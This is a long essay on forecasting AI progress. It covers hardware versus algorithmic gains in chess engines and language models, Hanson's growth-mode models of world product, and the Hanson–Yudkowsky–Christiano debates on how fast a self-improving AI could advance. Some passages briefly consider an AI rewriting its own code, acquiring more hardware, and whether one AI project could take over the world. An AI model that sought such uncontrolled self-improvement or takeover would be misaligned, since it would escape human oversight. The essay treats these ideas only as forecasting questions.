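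The fitted line accounts for most of the long-run improvement in Go, even though individual programs are scattered widely around it. Go programs' computing power grew by 0.29 powers of ten a year after 1990. At 246 Elo points for each power of ten, that comes to 71 points a year, compared with an average improvement of 84 points a year since the 1970s. The lower R² for Go therefore doesn't mean that computing power mattered less there.

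In Go, a new idea also created demand for hardware. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many partly random continuations. Two years later the team behind the Go program MoGo adapted the method to supercomputers, because the method could use their power well. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Buying so much hardware for Go would have made little sense before the new search method.

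### Swapping chess programs and machines

Experimenters can separate the effects of software and hardware in chess by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous hippke (2021), reports a match between Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, and Stockfish 13, one of the strongest of 2021. Both ran on the same modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it 941 Elo points behind, give or take 63.

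Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at this speed, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine was about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a Pentium from 1994. About 200 times as much computing power therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine. hippke credited the other 77% to better algorithms. The 274-point gain is less certain than the rest of the gap, because it comes from comparing ratings on lists that different groups compiled decades apart.

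A second test makes the division less clear. hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down until it played level with Rebel, and found that it then needed only one 800th of Rebel's computation. For Stockfish, then, an 800-fold increase in computing power is worth around 941 points, or about 320 for each tenfold increase. Rebel gained only about 120 for each tenfold increase. With these figures one can estimate how Stockfish would have played on the 1994 machine, assuming that its points are spread evenly over the range:

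| Program | 1994 machine | Modern machine | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 2,900 (estimate) | 3,630 | about 730 |
| Gain from software | about 485 | 941 | |

Hardware contributes 23% of the improvement if Rebel's owner buys the new machine before the new program, and about 60% if the owner buys the program first. The estimate of 2,900 is probably somewhat low, because extra speed adds more points on slow machines than on fast ones. A higher estimate would reduce the 60%, but the order would still matter because the new program makes better use of a fast machine.

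A related post on the same forum, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments on this question. By the rough figures above, nearly half of Stockfish's advantage over Rebel appears only on modern hardware.

Over shorter periods, the contributions of hardware and software look more equal. The hardware that a chess player could buy for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, according to hippke. Over those eight years, software efficiency therefore doubled five times, or every 19 months, and hardware speed doubled three times, or every 32 months. The faster hardware closed 189 Elo points of the gap between the two versions. That is half the gap on a public rating list, but only 30% of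 the larger gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing the versions against each other.

The same experimenter had earlier simulated a modern program on old hardware by limiting how many positions it could examine. Thompson and colleagues report that Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level with the power of a 100-MHz Intel 486 from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level in 1997 with hardware that Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second). A 486 of that speed performs about 70 MIPS, so Stockfish needed less than a 40,000th of Deep Blue's computing power. This also weakens Moravec's use of chess to check his retina estimate. If 70 MIPS can match Kasparov, then on Moravec's reasoning Kasparov's brain played chess with about one part in 1.4 million of its capacity, rather than one part in thirty.

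McCarthy was therefore right that better programs could replace an enormous amount of hardware in chess. His stronger claim, that the computers of 1976 might already be enough, has less support. In the same simulation, Stockfish's rating dropped to about 1,900, the level of a good club player, at just over 4 MIPS. That is still several times the speed of a PDP-10. A better program may exist, but the best software of four decades later did not bring such machines to champion level.

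### Algorithms in language models

Developers of language models measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute required had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute required fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. The interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3, so the data are consistent with algorithms improving much more slowly than training compute grew, or slightly faster.

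GPT-5 showed that a developer can improve on an earlier model without a larger training run. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found that it gained more from post-training, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks such as solving problems, than from making the initial training larger. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception, because OpenAI would eventually expand post-training as well. The compute figure for a final training run also leaves out the computing power used in the experiments that led to its design. Moravec had complained in 1978 that he could not run enough such experiments.

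Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. Earlier researchers had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed important inventions from small models and measured the loss, and found that these inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Together these explain an improvement of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.5 times a year in the earlier estimate.

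They found most of the missing improvement by varying the size of the models. The largest part came from the replacement of the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one step at a time, by the transformer, which processes all the words of a passage together. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Suppose the two designs make errors that fall with training compute C as

L(old) = a · C^(−α) and L(new) = b · C^(−β)

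To match the new design trained with compute C, a developer has to train the old one with G times as much, where

G = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the new design saves the same proportion at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute. With β 20% larger than α, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies G by 1.6, and ten such increases raise it a hundredfold. By including gains that depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold improvement. Much of that is extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a frontier language model.

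Progress is hard to divide between hardware and ideas because most of the improvement needed both, as with Stockfish on a modern machine. The transformer would have been of little use on the computers of 2012, and a developer limited to LSTMs in 2023 would have wasted much of the computing power available. Larger computers also let researchers discover which ideas work at large scale, so if the growth of computing power slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

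A forecaster who treats the two trends as independent may therefore overstate what software can do alone. A forecast can still include algorithmic progress, as Ajeya Cotra's forecast from biological anchors does. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Multiplying that by algorithmic gains of 1.5 to 2.5 times a year gives a doubling time of between just over three and about four months. Moravec's doubling time for brains, 15 million years, is then 44 to 55 million times as long, up from 35 million times with compute alone. But Moravec's figure covers only the mass of nervous systems. Evolution also changed their wiring and the density of their neurons, and nobody has measured how much extra brain mass those changes were worth, so the higher ratio includes design improvements in computing but not in brains.

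## Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Moravec compared the growth of brains directly with the growth of computers, while Hanson treated brain growth as the first in a series of growth modes, long periods in which some quantity doubles at a roughly constant rate. In the paper that gives 34 million years as the doubling time of the largest brains, he divided history into the growth of animal brains, then of the population of human hunters, then of farming economies, and finally of industry. Each mode was much faster than the one before, and Hanson asked how fast the next would be if the pattern held.

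The forecast is about world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, and contains no measure of intelligence or computing power. Machines that replace human labour appear only as a possible cause of the next jump.

Hanson revised the paper several times, and its numbers changed. He announced the idea on a mailing list on 5 June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). The version of 3 May 2000 contains both models explained here, and another followed in December.

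### Two ways to join the modes

DeLong had estimated world product back to one million BC by combining population figures with a simple rule for income per person. Hanson kept most of this series but replaced the figures before 10,000 BC, which came from a single source's forty-year-old speculation, with estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. According to *Modeling the human trajectory*, an essay written for the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, Hanson was the first to study output over so long a span, where others had studied population.

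Hanson's simpler model adds several exponentials together:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term represents an economy that grows at its own constant rate. A slow economy with a head start makes up nearly all of the total at first, and a faster one later overtakes it. In the May 2000 version, a sum of four terms fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of the four has a doubling time of 58 years, which matches no familiar era. Hanson thought the fit included this term only because a plain sum switches from one mode to the next too abruptly to match the slow start of the industrial revolution.

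He therefore also tried a formula called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, an economist's term for how easily one thing can replace another. It combines an old economy x and a new one y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum of the two economies. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two economies' rates, and the new economy's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). If the new economy is a thousandth the size of the old, its weight is about 0.1% in a plain sum, but 34% when a is 0.094, the value Hanson fitted for industry. For farming he fitted 2.4, which makes the switch sharp. He found the difference reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming improved each other's methods.

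The table gives both fits from the May 2000 version. A mode starts when its term becomes the largest.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Start (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Start (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
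| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the CES fit, although its squared error is only 8.5% smaller with the same number of free parameters. The two models fit the data almost equally well, but their dates for when industry took over differ by more than a century, and their growth rates for industry differ by more than a factor of two. In the CES fit, the world economy was still in the middle of a long transition in 2000, which is why it was doubling about every 15 years instead of every six. Hanson repeated in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) that the transition was unfinished.

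Hanson estimated the doubling time of the hunting mode from very few numbers. Growth from 10,000 people two million years ago to about four million at the end of the last ice age is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the figure in the table. Hanson took his early figures from genetic studies, and the geneticists had concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth. A population that stayed level for a million years and then rose quickly could have the same endpoints.

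### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson forecast the next mode by treating the past jumps in growth rate as samples. In the CES fit, hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If the next jump is the same size as one of these, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The plain sum gives a much less precise estimate because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, of about fifteenfold and fourfold.

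To date the next transition, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth. For the CES fit, he measured this growth either by the increase in world product or by the number of times the dominant term doubles. On the second measure, farming was the dominant term from 4856 BC to 2020, which is about 7.6 doublings of 909 years. The same number of 6.3-year doublings after 2020 takes 48 years and ends in about 2068, close to Hanson's 2067.

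| Version | Date of the next jump | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 announcement | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000, sum | 1963, 2032 or 2066; 2162 using brains | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| May 2000, CES, by growth of world product | 1976 or 1996; 2072 using brains | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| May 2000, CES, by doublings of the dominant term | 2067 or 2075; 2120 using brains | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
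| December 2000 | within the next century | days, not years |

Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. In the CES fit, industry had by 2000 multiplied world product by more than either hunting or farming had, even though the transition to industry was still incomplete. Anyone who takes the method at face value would have to conclude either that a jump was overdue or that modes do not all end after the same amount of growth. By December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

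In June 1998, the month of the announcement, Hanson used a different method and got a different date. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) models the supply of investment and the demand for it, and puts the change to a fast mode about 150 years away.

Hanson also checked how well his models would have predicted past growth. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the plain sum gives growth by a factor of 35 over the twentieth century, compared with the actual factor of 37 for world product. The CES fit gives a factor of 22, because with less data it puts the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

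Hanson chose the form of the models and the number of terms after seeing the whole series, so the test is not fully independent. It also tests growth within a mode that had already begun, while the forecast concerns a mode that does not appear in the data.

A harder test is to apply the method to the farming era. Using the CES figures, an economist who knew only about brains, hunting and farming would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by 150 and by 250, and expected the next doubling time to be about six years or about four. That is close to the 6.3 years fitted for industry. But world product had doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, so the economist would have expected farming to last for as many doublings, until about AD 3200. That is more than a thousand years too late for the start of industry.

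### Leaving out the brains

Hanson acknowledged that maximum brain size "does not translate very directly into world product". He included it because it seems an economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain, so brain growth was the relevant process before humans spread.

Without the brain mode, the whole pattern consists of two jumps. The forecast of speed hardly changes, since the estimates of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks remain and only the 2.1-week estimate is lost. The forecast of the date is weakened more. If a mode's length depends on how much world product grows, the CES fit's only remaining dates are 1976 and 1996, both wrong. If the length depends on doublings of the dominant term, 2067 and 2075 remain.

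Another problem with keeping the brain mode is that its doubling time depends heavily on which animals and what interval are measured. With Moravec's 15 million years, the doubling time shortens 67-fold from brains to hunting, and the same change would take industry's from 6.3 years to about five weeks. With the 1.67 million years estimated from Gingerich's hominin skulls, it shortens only about sevenfold, and the next doubling time would be ten months. The hominin figure is arguably better for the last stretch before hunting. But hominin brains kept growing through most of the two million years that Hanson assigns to hunting, so it is hard to call brain growth an earlier mode.

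Hanson also gave a longer series in an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008). He counted perhaps five eras, starting with the expansion of the universe, and put the jumps in growth rate between 60-fold and 250-fold. The 60 comes from using the 15-year doubling time observed for industry instead of the fitted six years. According to the printed article, he expected an upheaval greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson found this a bit too bold, since his last draft had said only that an upheaval might follow and might be as dramatic.

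### Whether one kind of growth tells us about another

Hanson's method assumes that brains, hunters, farms and factories have something in common that will also hold for whatever comes next. He had defended this assumption in September 1998 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected that a program able to improve its own code, which he called a seed AI, would become superintelligent very quickly. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky denied that conclusions carry over from one system to another and wrote that "this is not a time for analogic reasoning." He argued that evolution improves humans, so the improver and the thing being improved are different, whereas a seed AI would be both, and nature has no example of that.

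Hanson argued that forecasts should be based on other cases in which intelligence had grown. He thought those cases supported slow growth. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but people make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Whole economies improve together, rather than one creature improving alone. Most growth comes from many small gains, because large easy ones are rare.

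Yudkowsky argued that each gain in intelligence either yields enough further gains to keep the process going or does not. For illustration, suppose each improvement makes k more improvements of the same size possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process stops. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than a hundred. Steady progress needs k to stay very close to 1, so he expected sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks. But this calculation assumes a fixed k, and Hanson's point about easy improvements implies that k falls as work proceeds. Neither had a measurement of k for a program improving itself.

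Yudkowsky also used comparisons. He cited a few successful AI programs among many failures, the effects of writing and printing, and the rise of modern humans, which he developed into a separate argument about hominid brains. But he rejected using past growth to predict the speed of a new process. This left him without a doubling time or a date, which he accepted, saying he was guessing where the first bottleneck would be.

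Ten years later, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson defended his approach using a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster taking the inside view imagines in detail how a case will unfold, while one taking the outside view looks up how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Hanson's reference class contained the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From it he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most and lead to a doubling time of a week to a month.

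He also used the series to argue that no single AI project would take over the world. The advantage of starting a new mode seemed to have shrunk each time, partly because fewer generations pass in each doubling. With generations of 25 years, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and takes less than one under industry. New methods also became easier to copy, so innovators displaced other groups less. A reader objected that farming and factories are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. If so, the trend towards easier copying might not continue.

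Yudkowsky replied to the method in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He granted that the outside view works for predicting when students will finish their essays. In one experiment, students expected to finish ten days before a deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually had in the past. In such cases, a forecaster has many past examples produced by much the same causes, and the next case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was too unlike animal brains, farms and factories for their growth rates to be as reliable a guide.

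Yudkowsky called the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI with farming and industry and predicts a worldwide acceleration. Yudkowsky could compare it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and predict a far more abrupt change. Another writer on the same site had compared it with religious prophecies of a new world, which have never come true, and predicted that nothing would happen. Whoever turns out to be right will say afterward that his reference class was the natural one.

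In the comments, Hanson answered that he had never treated his projection as the end of the argument. He proposed judging a comparison by how well people understand its concepts and how well forecasts based on them have done. He asked Yudkowsky to examine "intelligence" and "self-improving" in this way, and to explain what detail those terms leave out. Hanson's own class has an advantage here because total growth rates are measurable and anyone can check the arithmetic. He also limits the class to changes that raised the growth rate of the whole, which excludes writing and cities. But that leaves at most four or five cases, too few to show whether such a class predicts anything, and Yudkowsky's alternative class has only two.

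### Unreliable data and a smoother curve

The measured growth rates are doubtful for most of the period. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong drew on the same book for those millennia, and Hanson took the figures from DeLong, so his estimate of how fast farming grew has the same weakness.

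Garfinkel mainly criticized a different model, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy instead of jumping between modes. He found very little evidence for it before the industrial revolution. In the data up to 1700, growth did not speed up significantly as population rose, which is consistent with a constant rate under farming. He thought a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fitted the data at least as well as continuous acceleration. He found Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that premodern growth was irregular, with some rough upper limit in each era.

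In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a model with more parameters will always fit better, and that three exponentials fit growth since 1500 badly. He also argued that farming-era growth cannot have been constant. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than any estimate allows. This objection is weaker against Hanson's model, in which the farming economy overtook hunting only around 4800 BC. From then to AD 1, the same rate gives about a hundredfold increase, and an error of 50% in the population of AD 1 would change that figure a great deal.

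Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the smooth alternative with much more careful statistics. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his equation is

growth rate = s · y^B

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, as it might if more people produce more ideas and everyone can use them. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

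With that value, each doubling of the economy takes about 68% as long as the one before. The most recent doubling took 19 years, so the next would take 13, then nine, then six, and the infinite series would end after about 41 years, in 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because his equation gives an economy of today's size a higher growth rate than it actually has.

Roodman read the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either accelerate greatly or collapse. He did not claim that output would become infinite, which is impossible. Earlier fits of this kind were poor forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. The curve Hanson fitted for comparison in May 2000 reached infinity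 in 2004.

Roodman also pointed out that adding exponentials, taken literally, implies that every later economy already existed among our ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. At 860 years per doubling, farming would have supported less than one person before about 23,000 BC. Hanson suggested a more realistic mechanism, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. His *Growth Mode Jump Example* illustrates this with a model from *Science* in which complex skills survive only where people live densely enough to copy one another's improvements. The model resembles Henrich's account of Tasmania, which Vaesen and colleagues later disputed.

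Growth by jumps can also end in an explosion because, as Roodman noted, a cascade of ever faster modes leads to a singularity. If a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks lasted eight doublings, it would end after 18 weeks, and another 150-fold jump would cut the doubling time to two and a half hours. Hanson expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades at most.

### Growth since 2000

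Roodman reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Projected forward from the May 2000 figures, the plain sum predicts growth by a factor of about 2.4 over those years, and the CES fit predicts a factor of 2.7. The CES fit, which Hanson preferred, therefore did worse again, because it predicted that growth would accelerate towards a six-year doubling time and growth did not accelerate.

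The 37-fold growth of the twentieth century averages one doubling every 19 years, the same rate as from 2000 to 2019. Apart from the pandemic slump and rebound, growth since 2019 has been slower, at a little over 3% a year. These figures show no sign of a new mode. They are also a problem for the smooth model, because growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes.

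If the next jump in growth rate is as large as the jump from farming to industry, a longer doubling time for industry makes Hanson's next mode slower, because the jump is smaller and starts from a slower rate. An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 2.3 weeks. If industry's doubling time is 19 years, the jump from farming is only 48-fold, and the next doubling time is almost five months.

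Steady growth today is weak evidence about whether a jump is near. In Hanson's example, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks begins to show in 2041. It raises that year's growth rate by 6%, which would turn growth of 3% into 3.2%. The year before, it raises the rate by less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Economists would have only a few years' notice, and at first they could not tell the change from an ordinary good year.

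He therefore suggested looking inside the economy for something that already grows at the new rate. Scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when the whole economy took about a century to double. For the next mode he mentioned computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. Growth at that rate would be only about ten to twenty times faster than today's economy, a much smaller jump than the earlier ones. Training compute for frontier language models doubles in about five months, but mostly because developers spend more each year. Such trends call for caution because, by Hanson's own account, many activities grow faster than the economy for a time, and almost all of them slow down when the economy's size begins to limit them.

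## What the step from ape to human says about the speed of AI

One jump in Hanson's series, the arrival of humans, involved brains directly, and Yudkowsky thought it pointed to much more sudden change than Hanson expected. In late 2008 the two debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who know the history of the universe but have never seen intelligence. They have just noticed humans and their language.

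The sceptic extrapolates from the past. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything as complicated as a cell. He is therefore astonished by the suggestion that they might work a thousand times faster than natural selection. Chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so he expects them to be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The believer answers that a brain can judge designs it has never tried, because testing one design tells it something about others. But his boldest forecast is only that, a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade.

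When a reader objected that this was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and said it proved nothing. He wanted readers to appreciate how absurd the real outcome would have seemed beforehand. To argue that a similar surprise was likely with AI, he needed evidence about what evolution had gained by improving brains.

### Returns on better brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones (k = 1.0006), and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006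 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI that rewrites its code or rents more computers can finish a round quickly, while one that depends on a new chip factory needs years. Yudkowsky expected a large k and short rounds, partly because of what he thought human evolution showed.

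| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Brains grew about fourfold from ape to human | measured |
| Later improvements did not take much longer than earlier ones | measured for brain volume, inferred for intelligence |
| Selection for intelligence was roughly steady, or at least did not grow enormously | not measured |
| Better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable | inferred from the growth of brains |
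| Humans gained far more power over the world than apes | plain from history, but without an agreed unit |
| Engineers can improve minds at least as easily as evolution did | a judgement |

The first premise is roughly right. Gingerich's trend line for hominins rises 3.8-fold, and a human brain weighs a little over three times as much as a chimpanzee's. But Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between apes and humans to the brain's algorithms, meaning the way it processes information, rather than to its size. He reasoned that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an australopithecine's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution should have done it much sooner. This does not quite follow, because large brains need a lot of energy. If food limited their growth, evolution could have taken millions of years to produce human intelligence even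 if a larger brain was all it required.

Yudkowsky's argument about energy is more careful. Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do its work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If additional thinking were worth little, brains would shrink and do the same amount of thinking, just as a household with enough light spends less when bulbs become more efficient. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky inferred that additional thinking was still worth the energy it used. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used.

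Brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, with no improvement in their design. At most, brain growth shows that larger brains led to more offspring. As Yudkowsky pointed out, that involves two steps, from a larger brain to greater ability and from greater ability to more offspring, and nobody has measured them separately. González-Forero's model explains brain growth without direct selection for brain size, so even the combined benefit is open to doubt.

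Yudkowsky also argued from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals. When it does spread, it takes about

2 · ln(N) / s

generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. A mutation with a tenth of that advantage has a tenth of the chance and takes ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution should nearly have stopped, and the fossils show no such slowdown.

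This argument limits how fast the benefits to fitness can have shrunk, but not how fast the benefits to intelligence can have shrunk. Yudkowsky acknowledged that small gains in ability may have brought disproportionate rewards, for example if hominins preferred clever mates. An AI trying to improve itself would get no such bonus. He also thought that selection had probably shifted towards intelligence over time. In that case, brains could have improved faster without improvement becoming any easier.

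Whether returns shrink also depends on how ability is measured. In the chess data of Thompson and colleagues, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo points. But each doubling added 73 Elo points, which multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.5, so the gains are also exponential when measured as odds. Nobody has either kind of scale for comparing australopithecines with humans.

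Yudkowsky's conclusion undermines forecasts based on hardware as well as forecasts of gradual progress. He called attempts to date AI by extending Moore's law "entirely pointless", because every better algorithm changes what a given computer can do. The fossils used to estimate a doubling time for brains also gave him a reason to distrust such forecasts.

Yudkowsky still used evolutionary time as a rough guide to difficulty. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. Moravec's conversion implies an even shorter second stage. At ten million times the speed of evolution, the 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans would take just over two months. Yudkowsky gave no such figure,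 and he conceded that the stage up to *Homo erectus* might be especially easy for engineers, though he thought it unlikely.

### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, Christiano explained the jump differently. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his explanation at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". He argued that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would be unsurprising if a few simple changes made them much better at these things. In his account, once hominins began to benefit from learning from one another, evolution started to favour that ability, and it improved quickly.

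On this view, evolution made steady progress at what it was selecting for, and technology leapt ahead because evolution had not been selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, aim at useful ability from the start. If general intelligence is valuable, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so it should first appear in a weak form and then improve. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" case means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

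Simple changes to an ape must have been possible, or humans would not exist. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought the main question was whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent changes. Christiano's argument depends on developers finding them early, while their systems are still weak. If they overlook one until their systems are otherwise powerful, progress could be abrupt even though they were always trying to make those systems useful.

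Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021, in a written commentary on the essay and a discussion that followed. He argued that a fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up many new fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals also enabled humans to build nuclear power stations. He concluded that such changes are possible and that AI developers might come across one too. He also denied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology must have even a tenth of the effect, since chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but no space programme.

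The step from ape to human is a counterexample to the claim that progress must be smooth, but it does not show that AI progress will be sudden. We can infer little from one large step in the evolution of brains about how often such steps occur, or whether developers will reach one by their own route. Yudkowsky himself thought progress might be smoother with gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to reduce a model's errors. He thought it could learn a great many shallow patterns before producing anything as deep as human thought.

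Progress on Christiano's smooth path could also become very fast. He imagined AI systems that double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so the pattern would have to break down within a year. Until then, each step would follow from the one before. The two men disagreed mainly about how much warning and how much useful but limited AI there would be before progress became that fast.

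### Culture and the scaled-up ape brain

Hanson attributed the jump from ape to human to culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that an individual human without the benefit of cultural evolution is not much better than a chimpanzee. Humans gained the ability to accumulate innovations, which requires watching what someone else does, mapping it onto one's own body and having enough fine control to copy it. Modest improvements in each of these skills could have taken hominins past the threshold for accumulating innovations without any new brain architecture.

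In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson added that the change at first brought only faster innovation, not better performance. This fits the long delay between modern-sized brains and farming. It also suggests that a more capable AI would not automatically get the same benefit as humans did, because language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. Genes do not pass on what an animal learns in its lifetime, so most of that knowledge was lost until hominins could teach it. Developers, by contrast, can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in minutes.

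Yudkowsky had considered this explanation in 2013. He agreed that language and large populations accounted for part of the gap, and that the first ability to accumulate knowledge might have brought most of the benefit. But he thought that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans, as such a young species, had already passed every important threshold. An AI might be able to copy itself, add more hardware and rewrite its own code, which humans cannot do, but this does not show that the next threshold would bring as large a gain as the last.

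Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that the human brain is broadly a scaled-up primate brain. Neuron counts support this, since humans have no more cortical neurons than expected for a primate brain of that size. Hanson infers that something outside the individual brain must explain most of the difference in achievement, while Yudkowsky infers that a few changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Yudkowsky attributes the similar anatomy to how slowly evolution builds one change on another. A gene that helps only in combination with a second gene cannot spread by selection until the second is common. If each step takes 875 generations, only about 146 steps fit one after another into the 3.19 million years of Gingerich's record, although many independent changes can spread at the same time.

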